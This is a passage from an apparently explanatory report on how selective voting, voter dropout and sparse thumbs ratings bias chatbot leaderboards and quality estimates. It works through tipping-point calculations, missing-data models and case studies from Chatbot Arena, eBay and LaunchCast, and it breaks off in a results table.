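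| Recorded lead (rating points) | Response ratio that erases it | Silent users who prefer the leader at the tipping point, 42% vote rate | Same, 10% vote rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.02 | 49.7% | 49.95% |
| 17 | 1.10 | 48.3% | 49.7% |
| 56 | 1.38 | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 39.9% | 48.4% |

The last column shows why both forms should be published. When only a tenth of users vote, a 100-point lead disappears if 48.4% of silent users prefer the leader and 51.6% prefer the other model. That split is nearly even, but it requires the leader's supporters to be 1.78 times as likely to vote as the other model's.

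Accounting for sampling error lowers the threshold. In the example, the 95% interval for model i's lead starts at 6 points, so a response ratio of about 1.035 is enough to make the interval include zero. An operator who publishes a claim that one model is reliably ahead should report this lower threshold as well.

### Tipping points for a whole leaderboard

A model's rank depends on its battles with many opponents, so a full analysis has to refit the ranking. The operator can give each silent battle the win probability that the published scores predict, then lower one model's probability by the same number of percentage points in all its silent battles and refit. The operator repeats this with larger reductions until the model loses its place. The smallest reduction that changes the rank is the model's tipping point. It would be 4.1 percentage points for model i if the leaderboard contained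 only the two models in the example.

A quicker method assumes that each model's supporters vote at the same rate whichever opponent it faced, though this rate can differ between models. Suppose adjacent models are three points apart. If no model's supporters are more than 1.05 times as likely to vote as any other's, a model in the middle of the table could belong up to two places higher or lower. With a limit of 1.1, it could belong up to five places higher or lower. An operator could publish this range beside the rank range that accounts for sampling error.

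Varying the request to vote can provide the evidence about silent users that readers need to judge whether a tipping point is close. In the invented experiment, the voters added by the large request favoured model i by 4.2 percentage points less than those who voted after the small request. If the silent users in the 10,000-battle example differed from voters by the same amount, model i would lose its lead.

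### How few votes decide first place

A related check is to find how many recorded votes an analyst would have to delete to change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They deleted the votes that contributed most to the higher-ranked model's lead, refitted the scores and checked whether the order had changed. To test a top five, they compared each model inside it with those outside, starting with the closest pairs. Testing about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

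| Data | Votes | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| VisionArena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and deleting two votes swapped their ranks. In each of these votes, one of the previews had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets strongly influence the ranking because the fitted scores make them very unlikely. One of the prompts asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and the voter preferred a list of general AI projects to one tailored to C++.

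Chatbot Arena's other ranking method uses confidence intervals. It places a model below only those whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can tie for first. Deleting 29 votes was still enough to change which models tied for first.

MT-bench, the most stable of the five, uses expert judges and 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that these features explain its stability. It also covers only six models, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them. Such gaps affect stability. When the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena battle involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two.

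The method confirms every reversal it finds, but it can miss others. Several votes may have a large combined effect even if none stands out alone, so failing to find a small set of votes that reverses a ranking does not prove that the ranking is stable.

A worst-case deletion shows that a ranking is fragile, but it is not evidence of bias. The analyst chooses which votes to delete based on how they affect the result, and the people who cast them may have been sincere. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other platform they studied, the leader stayed first in all 100. They also ranked American professional basketball teams and found that deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Every basketball game has a recorded result, so silent users cannot have caused that fragility.

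Selective voting usually affects many ordinary votes rather than a few influential ones. Suppose a model would win 2,500 votes, but its supporters are 1% less likely to vote than other models' supporters. It loses 25 votes, and its score falls by about two rating points. It could easily lose first place on a leaderboard where deleting two votes swaps the top models.

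## Voters who leave and voters who return

An arena voter who leaves casts no more votes, so the group that judges the next model depends partly on how earlier battles went.

### When a conversation ends

The length of a conversation doesn't show whether the user left satisfied. *MonitrLLM* (2026) combined chat transcripts with participants' own reports of whether the conversation had succeeded. Failed conversations had 6.1 user messages on average (median 4), and successful ones had 3.1 (median 2). One participant abandoned a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". A researcher with only the log couldn't tell this participant from a user who left because their code finally ran.

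*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) likewise found that satisfaction falls as coding conversations get longer, because users spend the extra turns fixing errors. But length also depends on the user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days sent more messages per conversation and completed more tasks. An operator who counted every long conversation as a failure would therefore mistake many frequent users for dissatisfied ones. The finding about completed tasks is uncertain, because an AI model judged completion and two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a sample.

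The last exchange before a user leaves can be more informative than the length of the conversation. *RAW* (2026) uses ordinary logs to estimate how much a refusal raises the chance that the user stops. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a borderline request once and comply with a similar one later. The method compares prompts with similar content and similar moderation risk scores, and assumes that which of them the model refuses is random. This assumption fails if something else, such as an angry tone earlier in the conversation, makes both a refusal and a departure more likely. An arena could use the method to find which models' refusals drive users away before they vote, but it would not show how those users would have voted or whether they return another day.

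### Who comes back

*RAW* cites research in which about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. These figures don't show how many people had the same failures and stayed. If failures drive people away, the voters who remain had fewer failures, more patience or lower standards than those who left.

Returning users may also have differed from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users between April and September 2024. Those who became frequent users already behaved differently in their early conversations, and individual habits changed little. Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as those within individuals, because new users differed from earlier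 ones. A comparison of an arena's veterans with its newcomers may therefore mostly reflect which users stay rather than what they learn.

Some people return after a long absence. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model-access service OpenRouter, found that some groups of DeepSeek users shrank at first and grew again two or three months after they started. An operator who defines dropout as 30 days without a visit should check whether a 90-day limit changes the results.

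Arena pairs models at random, so dropout that depends only on earlier battles doesn't give either model in a new battle an unfair advantage among the people using Arena at the time. But it does change the population that the ranking describes, and a model released later may face a different mix of voters than an earlier one.

### Weighting voters by their history

Suppose 1,000 newcomers each complete one battle, and half of them have a bad experience, which the log records as a "both are bad" vote. Half of these newcomers return, while 80% of the others do. On their second visit, everyone who returns votes on models A and B. Of the people who had a bad first battle, 60% prefer B, compared with 40% of the others.

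| First battle | Newcomers | Returning voters | Votes for B | Weight per vote | Weighted votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 500 | 250 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Not bad | 500 | 400 | 160 | 1.25 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 310 | – | 500 |

Model B wins 310 of the 650 votes, or 47.7%, and appears 16 rating points behind. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its group's return rate splits the votes evenly, which is the correct result for the original 1,000 newcomers.

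*Sequential weighting* repeats this calculation at every visit. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed it in *Analysis of Semiparametric Regression Models for Repeated Outcomes* (1995). The weight of a vote at visit t is

1 / (p₂ × p₃ × … × p_t)

where each p is the estimated chance that a voter who made the previous visit also makes this one, given everything recorded so far. At the return rates above, a voter who comes back after two bad battles gets a weight of 4, and one who comes back after two good battles gets 1.56.

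Arena users have no scheduled visits and may return without voting. *Inverse-Intensity-Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout* adapts weighting to irregular visits. To account for visits where a person gives no answer, it also multiplies the weight of each recorded answer by the inverse of the chance of answering. If 40% of returning users with a given history vote, the weights of their votes are multiplied by 2.5.

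Hogan, Roy and Korkontzelou (2004), in *Handling drop-out in longitudinal studies*, demonstrate sequential weighting on a trial that tested whether exercise helped 281 women stop smoking. After the target date for quitting, women who were still smoking dropped out in 3.6% of weeks, and women who had stopped did so in fewer than 1%. They used logistic regression to predict dropout from the previous week's result, smoking history, depression and other characteristics. Most weights were between 1 and 2, and the largest was about 4. Weighting lowered the estimated success rate in both the exercise group and the control group, but did not change the estimated effect of exercise, because the odds of success fell by about the same proportion in each group. Similarly, dropout among dissatisfied arena voters could distort the share of "both are bad" votes more than the comparison between two models.

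The weights become less reliable with each visit. If every battle has an even chance of being bad and the return rates stay the same, only about 21 of the 1,000 newcomers would reach a tenth battle. Anyone who got there after nine bad battles would need a weight of 512, but the group would almost certainly include no such person. Su, Seaman and Yiu reduce this instability by choosing weights that directly balance the recorded characteristics (*Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout*, 2022). They also vary the assumption that people with the same history would have given the same answers on average whether they stayed or left.

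That assumption can fail without changing the return rates in the log. Suppose that after a bad first battle, 45% of voters who would prefer B return, compared with 57.5% of those who would prefer A. Half of the group still returns, so the operator gives each vote a weight of 2. But only 135 of the 250 returning voters choose B, instead of 150, and the weighted result is 47% for B when the true figure is 50%.

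### When leaving depends on the missing verdict

Statisticians have three main ways to model dropout that depends on answers nobody recorded. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, set them out side by side. Let y stand for a voter's verdicts, r for the visits at which the voter gave one, and b for a hidden trait:

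selection model: P(y) × P(r given y)

pattern-mixture model: P(r) × P(y given r)

shared-parameter model: average over b of P(y given b) × P(r given b)

The best-known selection model for repeated visits comes from Diggle and Kenward (1994), in *Informative Drop-Out in Longitudinal Data Analysis*. Applied to an arena, its dropout equation could be

log-odds of leaving before visit t = a + c × y_(t−1) + d × y_t

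Here y_(t−1) is the voter's satisfaction at the last visit, and y_t is the satisfaction they would have reported at the next visit. If d is zero, leaving depends only on data already in the log. Satisfaction at a later visit can't cause an earlier departure, so y_t is a proxy for something unrecorded, such as a change in what the voter needs.

Like Heckman's model, this one assumes that the outcomes follow a normal distribution. If the voters who return report fewer low scores than that distribution predicts, the shortfall counts as evidence that dissatisfied voters left. The same shortfall would appear if satisfaction was never normally distributed, and Hogan and colleagues point out that nobody can check this when the scores are missing. Diggle and Kenward found evidence of selective dropout in two studies of dairy cows and a trial on depression, but that evidence depends on the same assumption.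 An arena would also have to adapt the model, because its voters choose among four options instead of giving a score.

A pattern-mixture model groups voters by when they left and averages the groups. In the table above, 65% of the newcomers returned and 47.7% of those preferred B. If m is the unknown share of the others who prefer B, the result for everyone is

0.65 × 47.7% + 0.35 × m

The operator has to supply m, and the tipping point is 54.3%. For voters who visited several times, the operator could instead fit a straight line to each group's earlier answers and extend it past the point where they left, but this doesn't work for voters who came only once.

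A shared-parameter model assumes that a hidden trait, such as strictness, affects both verdicts and dropout. Strict voters, for example, might choose "both are bad" more often and leave sooner, but among equally strict voters, leaving is unrelated to the verdict. Repeated votes help the model estimate each person's strictness. When most people vote only once or twice, the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the trait, which Hogan and colleagues say is usually chosen arbitrarily. These models also usually assume that the trait never changes. *A discrete time event-history approach to informative drop-out* (2013) relaxes that assumption by letting people move between hidden states, which would suit an arena whose voters become stricter.

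All four methods can run on an ordinary log if it links each voter's visits, but each needs an assumption about the missing verdicts.

| Method | Main assumption | What the log must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential weighting | People with the same recorded history would vote alike whether or not they return | Every visit, including those without a vote |
| Diggle–Kenward model | The verdicts and the dropout follow the chosen equations | Repeated verdicts, preferably scores |
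| Pattern-mixture model | The operator knows how leavers differ from stayers, or can extend their earlier trend | The date of each voter's last visit |
| Shared-parameter model | One hidden trait explains the link between verdicts and leaving | Several verdicts from many voters |

Sequential weighting is the most practical starting point, because the operator can inspect the weights and test how well the weighting model predicts who returns. The operator can then use a pattern-mixture calculation to see how much the result would change if voters who leave differ from those who stay.

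### Why the log can't settle the question

Molenberghs and colleagues proved that for every model in which dropout depends on missing answers, there is another that fits the recorded data equally well and in which dropout depends only on recorded answers. The proof splits a fitted model into a part that describes the recorded data and a part that predicts the missing answers. Replacing the second part changes the conclusions without affecting how well the model fits the recorded data.

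In the example of unequal return rates, 54% of the voters who returned after a bad first battle chose B. An operator could assume that 54% of those who left also preferred B, or that 66% did, which was the true figure in the example. Both assumptions predict exactly the same log, but the first puts B 21 rating points behind and the second makes the models equal.

A survey before Slovenia's independence plebiscite shows how large such differences can be. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) reports four models that fitted the survey equally well but estimated the share of people who would attend and vote yes at 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%. The true figure was 88.5%. Assuming that the missing answers were ignorable gave 89.2%, the closest of the five estimates. The same assumption may not suit an arena, where people have different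 reasons for not answering.

Survey researchers can get extra information from a *refreshment sample*, a new random sample questioned at the same time as the people who remain from the original one. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues tested this in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013), using simulated data on 10,000 original participants and 5,000 new ones. They set one parameter in the equation for the later answers to 0.30. A model that assumed ignorable dropout estimated it at 0.54, whereas one that let dropout depend on both the earlier and the later answer estimated it at 0.30. The second model assumes the two answers don't interact in their effect on dropout.

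Arena's newcomers resemble a refreshment sample, but they choose to visit, and next year's newcomers may differ from this year's. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, points out that the usual corrections also assume that earlier participation doesn't affect later answers. If practice teaches voters to notice mistakes, the difference between veterans and newcomers reflects both learning and selective dropout. When 80% of participants remain and their answers follow a bell curve, the average effect of participation on those who stayed can only be narrowed to a range 0.70 standard deviations wide without further assumptions.

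### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested whether voters' standards changed on Chatbot Arena, using 1,260,967 votes cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. Each model was either a dated release that its company offered as a fixed version or an open model with published weights. The researchers compared votes on the same pair at different times, so a change in which pairs the site showed could not create a trend.

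The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of votes for a winner fell by about as much, and the share of ties hardly changed. Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

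Harder questions don't appear to explain the rise, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts in single-turn conversations. Companies might have changed the hidden instructions or settings of a supposedly fixed model, but the share also rose by 1.16 points a month for models whose answers stayed the same length. When the researchers allowed for changes to the website, their estimates ranged from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely they divided the period.

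Turnover alone doesn't explain the rise in "both are bad" votes. If lenient voters left and strict ones stayed, the overall share of these votes could rise, but each voter's own share would stay the same on average. Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 percentage points a month within the same identifier. Newcomers also started out harsher over time, with the share among first recorded votes rising by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived.

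The within-voter figure covers only people who came back, so it can't show whether those who left had also become stricter. Comparing first votes avoids this problem, but people who joined later may have differed from those who joined earlier. In any given month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to choose "both are bad" than less experienced voters. Practice may have made them stricter, or strict people may be more inclined to keep voting.

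The identifiers are imperfect because they come from network addresses. Colleagues in one office may share an identifier, so a rise within it could reflect votes from different people. One person may also have several identifiers, so a "first" vote may come from a returning visitor on a new phone. Hicke and Tomlinson considered such identifiers far less reliable than the account logins and cookies they used for Copilot.

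The log also omits users who don't vote. Suppose that 20% of users would always call both answers bad and the rest never would, and that at first 30% of the unhappy users vote, compared with 40% of the others. The recorded share of "both are bad" votes is then 15.8%. If the unhappy users' vote rate rises to 50%, the recorded share becomes 23.8%, although nobody's standards have changed. That is about the same increase as in the fourteen pairs. I know of no particular evidence that this happened, but the log can't rule it out because it contains only votes.

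### Why stable comparisons can still be biased

In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner was flat at about 66.5%. Earlier, it had fallen as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, during months with few votes and few models. From December 2023, it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level.

The 95% interval for the change over the 2024 period runs from −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points, or about 15 rating points in either direction. Fifteen points is small compared with the average gap of about 119 points implied by a 66.5% win rate, but it equals about five places among the leading models of March 2026. Individual pairs could also have changed in opposite directions, which the average would not show.

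A flat trend doesn't rule out selective voting either, because a response ratio that stays at 1.1 produces the same false lead every month. The trend shows only whether the combined effect of preferences and selective voting changed.

Harsher standards can also change the scores even when voters' relative preferences stay the same. Suppose voters pick a winner in 64% of votes on a pair of models, and two thirds of those votes go to the stronger model. If the ranking counts every other vote as half a win for each model, the gap is 75 rating points. If enough voters switch to "both are bad" that only 50% of votes pick a winner, and the two-thirds split stays the same, the gap shrinks to 58 rating points. That switch of 14 percentage points is about the size of the rise in 2024. Arenas that pool votes from different periods could therefore make models look closer simply because more of their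 battles took place later.

### The most active voters

The most active 1% of identifiers on Chatbot Arena cast 22% of the votes on unchanged pairs. They averaged roughly 60 votes each, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else. The monthly rise in "both are bad" votes stayed at 1.65 points when their votes were removed, so these heavy voters did not cause the drift.

They could still affect a ranking. If 60% of their votes favour model B and everyone else is evenly split, B wins 52.2% of all votes and leads by 15 rating points. Giving each identifier the same total weight would cut that lead to less than one point. The better result depends on whether the ranking should describe the typical vote or the typical voter. In either case, the operator can calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole voter histories instead of single votes.

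*3D Arena* (2025), which ranks models that generate 3D objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes each. The paper concludes that participation is broad, since only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes. But based on the published figures, those users could have cast anywhere from 12% to about 65% of the votes. An arena should publish the share of votes that its most active users cast, because the number of such users doesn't show how much influence they have.

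### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

Without a correction, rising standards can hide progress. The average rating of the models in Chatbot Arena's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. If standards kept rising after August 2024, the later fall in this share, which Gostev reported, understates how much the answers improved.

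An arena can measure the drift by keeping some unchanged models in its battles. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% in January to 24% in June on one model's pairs, and by 8 percentage points on pairs of other models that haven't changed. Subtracting those 8 points leaves a rise of 1 point for the operator to explain. Without the comparison, the operator might conclude that the model had become much worse.

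*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested this correction on eighteen unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. This cut the average rise by about 86%, from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Afterward, three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

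The correction works whether voters' standards rose or the mix of voters changed, as long as the change affected all pairs equally. Unchanged models still receive new prompts, so a stricter reference would reuse saved pairs of answers to the same prompts. Neither reference can remove an error that affects only one model. If a model's refusals increasingly cause its critics to leave before they vote, the reference pairs won't show that loss, and the model's corrected share of "both are bad" votes will still be too low.

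## Ranking models from thumbs ratings and usage signals

Most chatbot users read one model's answer at a time instead of comparing two in a battle. They can choose to rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies compare models by the share of these ratings that are positive, or by usage signals such as how often people copy an answer.

These comparisons lack an arena's random assignment because users of a product often choose the model themselves. If they take hard coding problems to one model and ask another for birthday poems, the first may get more thumbs-down even if everyone rates every answer. Users also see only one answer, so their rating depends on what they expected. Ratings are also scarce. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites response rates of 0.5% to 5% for commercial chatbots.

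### Wrong levels, right order

Let q be the share of users whom a model's answers satisfy, r₊ the share of satisfied users who leave a rating, and r₋ the share of dissatisfied users who do. If satisfied users press thumbs-up and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the calculation used for battles gives

observed odds of a thumbs-up = [q / (1 − q)] × (r₊ / r₋)

The last fraction is the response ratio. Here it compares the satisfied and dissatisfied users of one model, instead of the supporters of two models as in a battle. The table shows its effect on two models, with two possibilities for model B.

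| Model | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Response ratio | Share of ratings that are thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 10% | 0.20 | 44% |
| B, same habits as A | 75% | 2% | 10% | 0.20 | 38% |
| B, quieter critics | 75% | 2% | 6% | 0.33 | 50% |

In the first two rows, both models look far worse than they are, but A is still ahead. When two models have the same response ratio, it cancels out of the comparison, so A's odds are 1.33 times B's both in reality and in the ratings. In the last row, B's dissatisfied users complain less, perhaps because they switch to another model, and B appears better than A. The order flips whenever B's response ratio exceeds A's by a larger factor than A's true odds exceed B's.

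The response ratio can also vary by topic. Suppose two models each satisfy 80% of users on every topic, and the response ratio is 0.1 for code and 0.4 for casual chat, whichever model wrote the answer. If people use the first model only for code and the second only for chat, 29% of the first model's ratings will be thumbs-up, compared with 62% of the second's. Post-stratification by topic corrects this error if every model gets the same topic weights.

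### Silent traders on eBay

Whether satisfied or dissatisfied people are more likely to respond depends on the platform. On eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other, satisfied people were much more likely to respond. Dellarocas and Wood studied 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002 in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (2006). Buyers left a comment after 68% of the auctions, and 99% of those comments were positive. They estimated that only 79% of buyers were satisfied.

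They could estimate this because each auction had two possible raters. They used auctions where both people commented to measure how often a good experience for one went with a good experience for the other, and auctions where only one commented to measure how often the other stayed silent after a positive or negative comment. According to the published counts, buyers stayed silent in 26% of the auctions where the seller left a positive comment and about 70% of those where the seller left a negative one. Since problems for one side often meant problems for the other, this suggests that many silent buyers were unhappy.

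The simplest version of the model uses the 16 possible combinations of buyer and seller feedback to estimate 15 unknowns. It assumes that people either report their experience truthfully or say nothing. Satisfied buyers commented an estimated 82% of the time, mildly dissatisfied buyers 2%, and very dissatisfied buyers 41%, though the last figure could be anywhere from 22% to 77%. Dissatisfied buyers overall commented only about 4% of the time, so the response ratio is about 20. This version put the share of satisfied buyers at 81.5%. The estimate of 79% comes from a version that also uses the timing of comments and lets one person's comment influence the other's.

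Some buyers may have left no rating because they backed out and had no purchase to rate. Sellers complained in 81% of their negative comments that the buyer never paid. The model may therefore count some buyers who changed their minds as dissatisfied.

A later comparison supports the same conclusion without a model. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011, 0.39% of 44 million American eBay transactions received negative feedback, while 1% led to a formal dispute. Buyers may have kept quiet because an angry seller could harass or sue them.

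We can learn little about thumbs ratings from eBay's response ratio, because a chatbot cannot retaliate. The method does not apply to chatbots either, because only one person can rate each conversation. But Dellarocas and Wood also recommended that eBay publish the number of transactions without feedback, and a company can similarly report how many answers each model gave alongside its ratings.

Biased ratings can still separate good sellers from bad ones. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) modeled how buyers learn and calibrated the model to eBay's records. After 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. The formula predicts this if customers of different sellers have similar response ratios. However, telling a good seller from a bad one is much easier than ranking two leading language models that satisfy almost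 the same share of users.

### Chosen songs and random songs

To see how volunteered ratings differ from a complete set, researchers need ratings of things that people did not choose to rate. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) collected some from listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, where people could give the current song one to five stars. In 2006, they asked listeners to rate ten random songs, then compared 5,400 people's answers with the ratings those people had already given while using the service. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs.

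The difference came from which songs people had rated, not from people becoming harsher critics. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well. Part of the difference arose before anyone decided whether to rate, because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked. Chatbot users do something similar when they choose a model or stop asking it for things it does badly.

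When asked directly, about 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The researchers also asked how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Hate | 78% |

These figures are too high for ordinary listeners, because everyone in the group had already rated at least ten songs. The more useful finding is that people with strong opinions in either direction were the most likely to respond.

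This pattern can reverse a ranking even if users treat every model alike. Suppose 10% of delighted users press thumbs-up, 10% of annoyed users press thumbs-down, and only 1% of users who are merely content press thumbs-up.

| Model | Delighted | Content | Annoyed | Satisfied in total | Share of ratings that are thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% | 74% |
| Erratic | 50% | 35% | 15% | 85% | 78% |

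The steady model satisfies more people but gets a lower score, because most of its satisfied users don't leave a rating. A company could therefore choose the wrong model if it assumes that all its models have the same response ratio because they share the same buttons and users.

Marlin and colleagues point out that the usual test of a prediction method would hide such errors. Analysts typically set aside some volunteered ratings and check how well the method predicts them. But people also chose which of these items to rate, so a method can predict the ratings well and still be wrong about the items people chose not to rate.

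### Assuming how often people respond

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tried to estimate a chatbot's true quality from thumbs ratings alone. They tested their method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several language models from 1 to 10. They took four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, which gave a true quality of 62.5%. Software then sorted the prompts into 18 topics.

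Next, they simulated users who rate only some answers. In each topic, satisfied users responded at a rate drawn at random between 2% and 12%. Dissatisfied users responded more often, by a factor drawn between 1 and 10. They then hid GPT-4's scores and tried to estimate the true quality from the simulated ratings.

| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26.2% | – |
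| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
| Model with one pair of response rates for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Model with separate rates for each topic, vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Model with separate rates for each topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Weighting corrects the mix of topics but not the extra complaints within each topic, so it closed less than a third of the gap between the raw share and the true share. The last method did best. It uses *priors*, ranges of plausible values that the analyst supplies before looking at the data. The priors were centered on a response rate of around 7% for satisfied users and around 2.5 times that rate for dissatisfied users.

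The method needs these priors because the two counts for each topic cannot determine the three unknowns q, r₊ and r₋. The two vote counts for a pair of models in a battle log have the same limitation. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers on a topic, 35 get a thumbs-up and 65 get a thumbs-down. These counts fit a case where half of the users were satisfied, and 7% of the satisfied users and 13% of the dissatisfied ones responded. They fit equally well if 70% were satisfied and the response rates were 5% and about 22%, or if 35% were satisfied and both rates were 10%.

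The estimate of quality therefore depends directly on the assumed response rate. In this example, the estimate is 3.5% divided by r₊, so an analyst who assumes 5% instead of 7% gets 70% instead of 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan correctly stress that they put no informative prior on quality itself, but once the counts are known, a prior on response rates has almost the same effect.

### How far to trust the correction

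The method's priors were unusually good in the simulation. A random number between 2% and 12% averages 7%, exactly where the researchers had centred their prior for satisfied users. A company would not know the equivalent figure for its own users. The 95% interval contained the true quality in all 50 runs of the simulation, but every run used the same well-placed prior, so the results do not show what happens when the prior is wrong. The intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs.

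The table gives the error of three methods, in percentage points, at different strengths of selective response. It shows when the priors help and when they hurt.

| Largest factor by which dissatisfied users respond more | Raw share | Weighting by topic | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

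When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the raw share was nearly right and correcting it made the estimate worse, because the correction was based on the assumption that dissatisfied users complain more. The correction helps only if the company already knows that its ratings have a large bias in that direction. The eBay study found a large bias in the opposite direction.

For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the company's own counts. In their example, 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. They assume for convenience that half of all users are satisfied, which implies response rates of 10% and 20%. But putting those rates back into the formula with the same counts gives a quality of 50%, the figure they assumed, and this happens whatever the counts are. They reply that their priors are wide enough to cover any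 plausible level of quality. Wide priors help the interval include the truth, but they still pull the estimate towards 50%.

Two other features made the test easier than real use. The simulated users rated 16.7% of answers, several times the rate that the researchers cite for real products. The researchers also dropped the 49% of prompts that the software could not assign to a topic. In a real product, these would be the unusual requests, which a model might handle worse than common ones.

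Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a commercial chatbot whose raw ratings suggested a quality of 34% when the true figure was 83%. By the formula above, its dissatisfied users would have been about nine times as likely to respond as its satisfied ones. Both percentages come from Gupta and Morandi's earlier disclosure of the same method, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025). Morandi and Viswanathan describe the 83% as "recovered" and acknowledge that the disclosure contained no public, reproducible test, so the figures are weak evidence about how biased thumbs ratings usually are.

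Even if the correction works, it does little to improve model rankings. The researchers expect the same priors to remain valid for new versions of a model as long as the buttons don't change. If response rates are the same for every model, the raw ratings already rank the models correctly within each topic. If the rates differ, as they did for the steady and erratic models, priors shared by all models cannot correct the difference.

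### Copying as a sign of approval

Companies can also look at what users do with an answer, which doesn't require anyone to press a rating button. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful. But a user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or may have been satisfied just reading it.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method meant to separate these possibilities. It trains a *reward model*, a model that scores answers. Developers use such scores to train chatbots and could also use them to compare chatbots.

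ImplicitRM treats a copy as the result of two things: the user was satisfied, and the user was inclined to act. For each answer, it estimates the chance p that the user was satisfied and the chance t that the user was inclined to act. If the user did not copy the answer, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With p at 60% and t at 50%, this comes to 43%. The method then treats the answer as 43% of a good example and 57% of a bad one, updates its estimates of p and t, and repeats the calculation. A simpler method would treat every uncopied answer as bad.

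This approach has the same weakness as the correction for thumbs ratings. For any one kind of answer, the log records only the share that users copied, p multiplied by t. A copying rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and half of those copied, or that 30% were satisfied and all of them copied. The researchers prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these hidden groups are already correct. They also assume that, for a given prompt and answer, a user's satisfaction is unrelated to the inclination to act, and that a copy always indicates approval. A programmer who copies faulty code to debug it would violate the last assumption.

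Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method's scores explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as bad | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
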